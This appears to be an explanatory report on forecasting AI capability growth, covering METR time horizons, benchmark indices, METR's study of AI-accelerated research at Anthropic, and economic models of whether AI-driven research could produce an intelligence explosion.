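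Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem among the shorter tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

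### How far away is a month of work?

A working month is about 167 hours. If a model's horizon is h hours and doubles every d months, it reaches a longer horizon H after t months, where

t = d · log2(H/h)

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If its 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week, reaching a working month, which is about 4.2 times as long, would take 2.1 doublings. That would take eight months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 14 months if it doubles every seven.

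Using the same model gives a better comparison of the 50% and 80% standards. METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. The model's 50% horizon is too long to measure well, so the table uses 16 hours, the top of METR's reliable range.

| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings needed | If d = 4 | If d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 50% | 40 hours | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
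| Mythos Preview, 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Mythos Preview, 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | March 2028 | August 2029 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the projected date by about ten months at the faster pace and 17 months at the slower one. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon would move the date by about half as much. With the faster doubling time, projections from both models reach the 50% standard in May 2027. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although METR measured the models on different test suites.

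All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. Forecasters strongly disagree about that, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges, and some expect each doubling to take less time than the last. One reason is that someone who can manage a six-month project may need few new skills to manage a twelve-month one. Using models released up to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a curve that accelerates towards infinity. But METR has the least data on the longest tasks, which would reveal an acceleration.

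A month-long horizon would also be less impressive than it sounds, because the people METR times start each task with little background. They work at the pace of a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid depending on a single suite. The index uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that also lets examiners compare candidates who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores.

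Suppose an old model scores 50% on one test and a new model scores 50% on another. These scores can't be compared directly, but if a third model gets 90% on the first test and 10% on the second, the second test must be much harder, so the new model is more capable. With enough overlaps like this, Epoch AI can put models from different years on one scale, even after the newest models have reached full marks on the older tests.

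Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose nearly twice as fast after early 2024 as before, and Todd concludes that progress has since stayed on the faster trend. METR's doubling times have also shortened. But both measures depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and companies began scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks at about the time progress sped up. The acceleration may therefore be smaller for other kinds of work.

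Index points also have no meaning outside the test, unlike the hours of professional time used for time horizons. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way a thermometer does. On this view, scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. If each point near the top of the scale represented a smaller real gain than a point near the bottom, steady progress would look like acceleration. The objection also applies in part to time horizons, as the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows. A bend in either curve is therefore better evidence that models have kept improving than that their improvement has sped up.

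AI companies now calculate versions of the index for their own models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's version is part of the evidence on how much AI speeds up research.

### Tests that fell within months

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its *ARC-AGI-3*, launched in March 2026, puts a model into small games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People could solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

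This result matters to the case for long timelines because Patel and Erdil both treat unfamiliar games as a test of something current AI lacks. On this version of the test, AI closed most of the gap in eight months. However, the games are far smaller than a commercial video game, and nearly 30 points depended on the software around the model. People also adapt that software in ordinary use, so this doesn't invalidate the higher score, but a person facing a new kind of problem doesn't need anyone to prepare the setup first.

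The best score on FrontierMath, the test of very hard mathematics, also reached 94% by September. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI was solving important open problems by the same autumn. FrontierMath scores were therefore a good guide to real ability, at least in mathematics.

A score based on one try at each question may not show how consistent a model is. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a test's questions correctly. One always fails the same tenth of the questions, while the other has a one in ten chance of failing each question. If both answer every question five times, the first still gets 90% of the questions right every time, but the second does so on only about 59%. Narayanan considers unpredictable failures like the second model's a barrier to unsupervised work. GPT-5 showed both patterns on METR's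 tasks near its horizon, always failing some and failing others only some of the time.

### Leaked questions and training to the test

A high score may overstate ability if the questions were in the training data, because the model can then remember answers instead of working them out. Sarma and colleagues cite documented leaks of this kind in widely used tests, and report that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because models reach top scores. They recommend questions that change every month and test sets that few people can see.

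Leaked test answers cannot explain much of the progress of the most advanced AI models. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, more importantly, open mathematical problems had no known answers to leak.

Training to the test is harder to rule out. A company can train its models on thousands of tasks that resemble a well-known test without seeing the test. The models acquire real skill, but their scores then exaggerate their ability at everything else. METR looked for this by estimating horizons in other fields. It found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models are therefore improving well beyond one suite of software tasks, but a week-long horizon in software cannot be used to predict the horizon in a field like video editing.

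### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

The most serious objection is Erdil's point that tests include only compact tasks that are easy to score. METR accepts much of it. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when the researchers judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

Companies have begun to publish figures for the work their staff give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its coding agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The task length at which they succeed half the time is somewhere near two or three hours, far below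 a working week.

The gap is wider at higher reliability. Faisal gives 80% horizons of about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes, after an adjustment, at OpenAI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the corresponding estimates from METR's chart are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Redwood Research had estimated only a two- to threefold gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work at AI companies.

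Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap. METR had not measured horizons for these models, so Naam inferred them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last 80% horizon METR measured, 3.1 hours for an older model, is about 12 times OpenAI's figure and 21 times Google's. Critics have also pointed out that some of the tasks employees give agents may be impossible. If a quarter of the short requests were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 80%. But these problems would have to be very large to account for the whole gap, and OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on the tasks in METR's original suite.

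Two other tests of ordinary work gave similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. METR asked models to design new tests for its researchers. Its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

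Models also show signs of progress on this kind of work. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks to estimate a rate of improvement, which matters more than the present gap. If the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI were 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach a working month in late 2029 if it doubled every four months, or in early 2032 if it doubled every seven. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That pace would put the date even later, but four months of data from one company is very little to extrapolate from.

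## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI agents that do well on tests may not help a company much, because its staff can spend the time saved checking for mistakes or waiting for chips. In its study of Anthropic, METR therefore measured how quickly the company's models were improving, then judged how much of the change was due to AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published it on 5 November. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data. The team did not try out the unreleased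 models, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, the progress made in the year to October 2026 would have taken nearly two years.

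Unreleased models make this estimate more persuasive. Someone who saw only the released ones could argue that progress had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks they rule out the single-jump story. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.)

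The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa traces this range to the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Solving a few more of the hardest tasks counts as a larger gain if those tasks lie far apart on the difficulty scale than if they lie close together. This assumption seems to affect the 1.9 estimate more than any other.

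When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide.

From the index and evidence that METR could not publish, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team would not have been surprised if the true speed were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, a limit that AP (2026) left out when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

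### How much of the change is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic may also have been progressing unusually slowly before then, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

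Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI they now try far more of them, though humans still direct the work. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life". Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, so the 80% is best read as an informed guess.

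Outsiders can do little to improve on that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

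METR also disclosed facts that bear on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

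In the redacted public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

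The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the November study as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it.

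### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra works out in three steps why doubled progress would require researchers to be about ten times faster.

The first separates algorithms from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their contributions to its growth add up. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. Training compute still contributes only one, so algorithms must contribute three, triple their normal amount. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds of the total, their progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

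The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they need for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard way for economists to combine inputs. If labour (L) and experiment compute (E) matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(L × E)

With the same compute for experiments, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labour.

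The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI contributed much, hiring and growing compute offset this and kept progress steady. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at this pace, the necessary uplift would be about 10, though it could be much higher or lower.

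Cotra's uplift of 10 means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day, with reading, thinking and conversation sped up as well as programming. That is a bigger gain than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way and rarely do ten times the work.

The equal weighting of labour and experiments matters most to the result. If labour's weight is a instead of one half, and algorithms improve m times as fast, the necessary uplift is m to the power 1/a:

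| Algorithmic speedup | Labour's weight 0.3 | Labour's weight 0.5 | Labour's weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 21 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 39 | 9 | 4.8 |

A researcher who thinks experiments matter more than labour therefore has to believe in an enormous uplift, or else doubt METR's finding.

Cobb–Douglas also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. Under the weak-links formula, with labour and experiments weighted equally, a fixed supply of experiment compute would limit the algorithmic speedup to 2 however fast people worked, which rules out a speedup of 2.5. If METR's estimate and Cotra's first step are both right, either experiments limit progress less than that formula implies or AI has helped researchers get more out of each experiment.

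### From 80% of a doubling to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues wanted to isolate AI's contribution, and took METR's figures to imply that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their number follows if the causes of the speedup multiply. AI's 80% share of a doubling is then 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2 to the power 0.2, or 1.15. Adding the causes instead would give AI a multiplier of 1.8, which is only slightly higher.

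AI's share matters more, and the overall pace matters most. If the pace has doubled, a share of 50% gives 1.4 and a share of 100% gives 2. With the share held at 80%, METR's unsurprising range of 1.3 to 3 gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4. Cotra's first two steps then widen the range further:

| Overall speedup | AI's part, at 80% | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.3 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
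| 2 (METR's overall judgement) | 1.7 | 4.5 to 6.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 10 to 15 |

The last column assumes that training compute normally contributes between a third and a half of progress, and it leaves out the allowance for new ideas becoming harder to find. METR would not be very surprised if any of these rows were correct, even though they range from researchers with a very good assistant in the top row to a different kind of laboratory in the bottom row.

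### What staff report, and how much code they write

Cotra says her estimate of 10 "lines up surprisingly well" with those of Anthropic's staff, who in October put their own speedup from the best internal model at about 12 on average. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

METR has long distrusted such figures. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. People can easily notice that a program took an hour to write instead of a day, but forget the afternoon they spent debugging it.

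Outside estimates from earlier in the year were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's staff gave a figure of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster.

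If the estimates of 1.6 in spring and 10 in October were both right, the uplift grew sixfold in about half a year. This is possible, since much stronger models arrived in between and the lower figure covers only engineering. It seems more likely that the first number was too low, the second too high, or both. Forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an overall speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

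Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain for this reason. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nonetheless argues that the figure implies an uplift of more than 2 for researchers if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

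The dispute depends on how far extra code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. A commenter on Kwa's post points out that if programming used to take half of a researcher's time, and every unit of research needs fixed amounts of programming and other work, then even instant programming would only let the researcher do twice as much research, using twice as much code. By the same reasoning, code output could grow eightfold only if programming had taken at least seven-eighths of the time. It almost certainly didn't, so researchers must be using code in place of something else, such as careful thought about which experiment to run, or producing a lot of code that adds little.

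### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

This rise is remarkable, but it cannot by itself explain a large uplift. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. For a tenfold uplift, the other 74% would have to go at least 7.4 times faster. If a tenfold gain exists at all, most of it must therefore come from helping with work that people still lead. The calculation assumes that the percentage reflects how long the work would have taken people, which it might not if it is based on a count of tasks.

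People's attention is becoming the limit on how much AI agents can help. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have built tools to keep track of the agents. They can also save time by reading less, but they will then miss more mistakes.

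OpenAI reported in September that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a more modest gain. If a task takes three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a person has to redo every failure from scratch, the average time falls to 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4. The real gain could be larger, because agents can work on many tasks at once and attempt ones that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But raising the speedup from 1.4 to 12 would still take a lot of extra experiments.

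### Whether AI can do the research itself

In tests of research ability, AI does best where an experiment has a clear score, which helps explain why the gains are so uneven. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make some training code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed, according to Tom's Hardware. The company's training runs have not become 52 times faster, because this is one exercise and engineers had presumably already tuned the code that matters most.

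Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Because the tasks involve coding, this is only indirect evidence about research.

More direct evidence comes from a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings through a common forum.

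Anthropic chose the problem for those agents, and Sherburn chose the problems in *TasteVal*, where Opus 5.5 outscored the best human expert, so neither exercise shows whether an AI can choose which projects are worth doing. A company could still use an AI without that skill to speed up every project its people choose, but how much faster the company progresses would depend partly on how well they choose.

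## Whether faster AI research would feed on itself

If AI has already doubled the pace of progress at one company, the better AI that results might raise the pace again. I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

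Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that the explosion may not follow. Each machine might be able to improve on itself but take longer than its predecessor did, because the easy improvements are gone. Good's argument shows that there is a loop, but whether it speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly the machines get better at finding them.

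### How long each doubling takes

Economists describe that contest with a single number, r. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that

S = R^r

so each doubling of accumulated effort doubles the quality of the software r times. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that the effort made each month is proportional to S. The time between doublings follows in three steps:

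1. To double S, accumulated effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one.
3. The software is now twice as good, so the work goes twice as fast, and the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. The table starts from a first doubling of three months.

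| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 8 months | 19 months |
| 1 | The same | 9 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 12 months | About 160 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 28 months. No real process could do that, so something outside the formula would have to stop the growth.

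An r below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, efficiency takes 25 months to double three times. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took three months, three doublings would take 12 months, so research would run at about twice its old speed for a year. The fifth doubling would be the first to take longer than 8.4 months.

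### Estimates of r

AI does not yet do all the research, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did it. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of 1.

Much of this work comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In 2025 its researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly efficiency doubled with how quickly research effort grew in several fields, and estimated a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision. Epoch AI's estimates include a 2024 study of chess programs by Ege Erdil and two colleagues, and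 a 2025 study of vision and language models by Ho and Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli collected these figures and added a new one. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each central value, again assuming that the first doubling takes three months.

| Estimate | Field | r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
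| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 62 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 25 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 19 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 17 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 10 months |

Most of the central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges run from below 1 to above it. Across Tadepalli's range, ten doublings could take anywhere from nine months to about 900 years.

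Both halves of the ratio are hard to measure. In computer vision, the compute needed for a given accuracy is estimated to have halved about every nine months, but the uncertainty ranges from four months to 25. Research effort is even harder to measure, because a count of papers in one field leaves out ideas from other fields, and a count of one company's staff leaves out what they learned from outsiders. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

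Most of the estimates also measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas the loop depends on the compute needed to run one, because that determines how many AI researchers a company's chips can support. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on a study of prices for models that anyone can download. In that study, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after allowing for better chips, which on its own would put r at about 1.4. In another study, researchers retrained old models with and without particular innovations. Counting only the gains that do not depend on a model's size would put r at about 0.1. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 pools four such sources, which imply values of r that differ more than tenfold.

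### When AI can do only part of the research

The formula assumes that AI already does all the research and that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that if the second assumption held, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In this model, progress can feed on itself only if AI gets cheaper to run and takes over the remaining human tasks, both fast enough. Otherwise, there will be too few AI researchers to do their growing share of the work, or the tasks left to people will slow research as a whole.

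To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's suite. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. Automation is then 3.45 times as fast as the loop requires, though the range runs from 0.6 to 8.2. The true rate may be lower, because METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary research. But horizons have been doubling about every four months, and with Tadepalli's other central values, the requirement would fail only if they took more than about 15 months to double.

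Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are rough and come from different years. More usefully, the cost of running AI was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest progress on efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

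Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already sustaining itself. Historically, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index has taken roughly 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, achieving that gain through better software takes about 15% more accumulated research. In that case, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI companies at least 15% more productive at research.

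Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual speedup from each one-point rise in a model's score is at most 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than a Claude model from early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear speedup. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold speedup, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

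They published in September, before the staff's figure reached 12 in October. A rise from 4 to 12 would exceed the 15% threshold if Anthropic's best models gained fewer than about eight points over the same period, or fewer than about four if labour counts for only half of research effort. Because the staff figures are so rough, even clearly exceeding the threshold would be weak evidence that the loop now sustains itself.

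### The limit set by experiments

Neither r nor Tadepalli's model allows for the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Economists usually add them with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. With equal weights, research output is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

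Here the elasticity, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Suppose AI makes labour unlimited while K stays at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ approaches zero as L grows. Output then approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity (σ) | Most that unlimited labour can multiply progress |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

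An elasticity of 1 is the Cobb–Douglas case that Cotra used to estimate researchers' uplift. Below 1, small differences in elasticity greatly change the maximum speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that with an elasticity (σ) of 0.83, or ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress about 30 times faster. With σ at 0.8, the maximum is 16 times if experiments have half the weight and about 4 times if they have 70%.

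With a limit of 16, software progress could not keep accelerating forever, but it could still be very fast for a year. Suppose that r is 1 and that research effort has been growing 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the leading companies' staff. If effort suddenly rose to 16 times its present level and stayed there, the first year would bring about three years' worth of progress at the old rate. The second would bring less than one year's worth, because ideas would be harder to find and effort would no longer be growing. With a limit of 2, even the first year would bring only about 15% more progress than usual.

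Whitfill and Wu (2025) state in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that whenever the elasticity is below 1, a lasting explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed human staff would eventually cause one. They consider this implausible.

They then tried to measure the elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that time. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other. The first version of the analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would remove the limit.

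The second version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two versions differ only in the second input, which is raw compute in the first and, in the second, the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute became cheaper, but those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to pay. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on the second input. This implies that they were choosing the input in place of staff if it was getting cheaper, but paying more because they could not do without it if it was getting more expensive.

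Neither version is clearly right. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The second version, however, relies on worse data. It has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but if the true ratio has changed over the years, the second version's estimate could be badly wrong.

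Past progress is rough evidence against a very low elasticity. The formula is symmetrical, so with σ at 0.5, adding compute without adding staff could also at most double progress. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude, yet a shortage of staff has not halted progress. This evidence is weaker if progress depends on the number of large experiments, which may have changed much less.

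The right measure probably depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a clever researcher can save a lot of compute. But many methods work only at large scale, as Erdil has argued, and those may have to be tested at that scale.

### Ceilings, training time and scale

Diminishing returns are the most common objection to an explosion, but r already includes them. An r of 1.2 means that software has improved fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of improving it. The objection still matters if r falls as the field matures, which could happen because some improvements can be discovered only once. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

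Efficiency must also have a limit. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly perfects the parts of training it is good at and the remaining parts then hold back progress. By the weak-links formula, perfecting a stage that uses half of a training run's compute cuts the run's total compute by at most half.

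The height of the overall ceiling matters a good deal to Erdil, who gives the loop a 10–20% chance over the next three years. He told Patel that the loop has to run "for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out", and ten doublings are only three orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden estimated the ceiling by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review the guesses. Davidson has since agreed with critics that these figures are especially speculative and that the range should be much wider. A wider range makes an early stop more likely, but Davidson pointed out that it also makes very dramatic explosions more likely.

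Training also adds a delay, because a better method does not help with research until a company has trained a model with it, and large runs can last months. If r is 1.2 and no doubling can take less than two months, ten doublings would take 22 months instead of 19. With a minimum of three months, they would take 30, and the acceleration would disappear. Developers can avoid some of this delay by making an existing model cheaper to run or giving it better tools, neither of which requires training a new one. They can also use part of each efficiency gain to finish the next run sooner, but that part is then not available to make the model more capable.

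Another difficulty is that past gains may have depended on growing compute. In the study that retrained old models, the innovations it could account for made training about 6,900 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves only 2.6 for everything else. If new methods mostly help in bigger training runs, even a large number of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. A possible reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies were expanding their compute throughout those years, so they had little reason to look for methods that didn't suit large runs. AI researchers without new chips would look for those methods, but nobody knows how much they would find.

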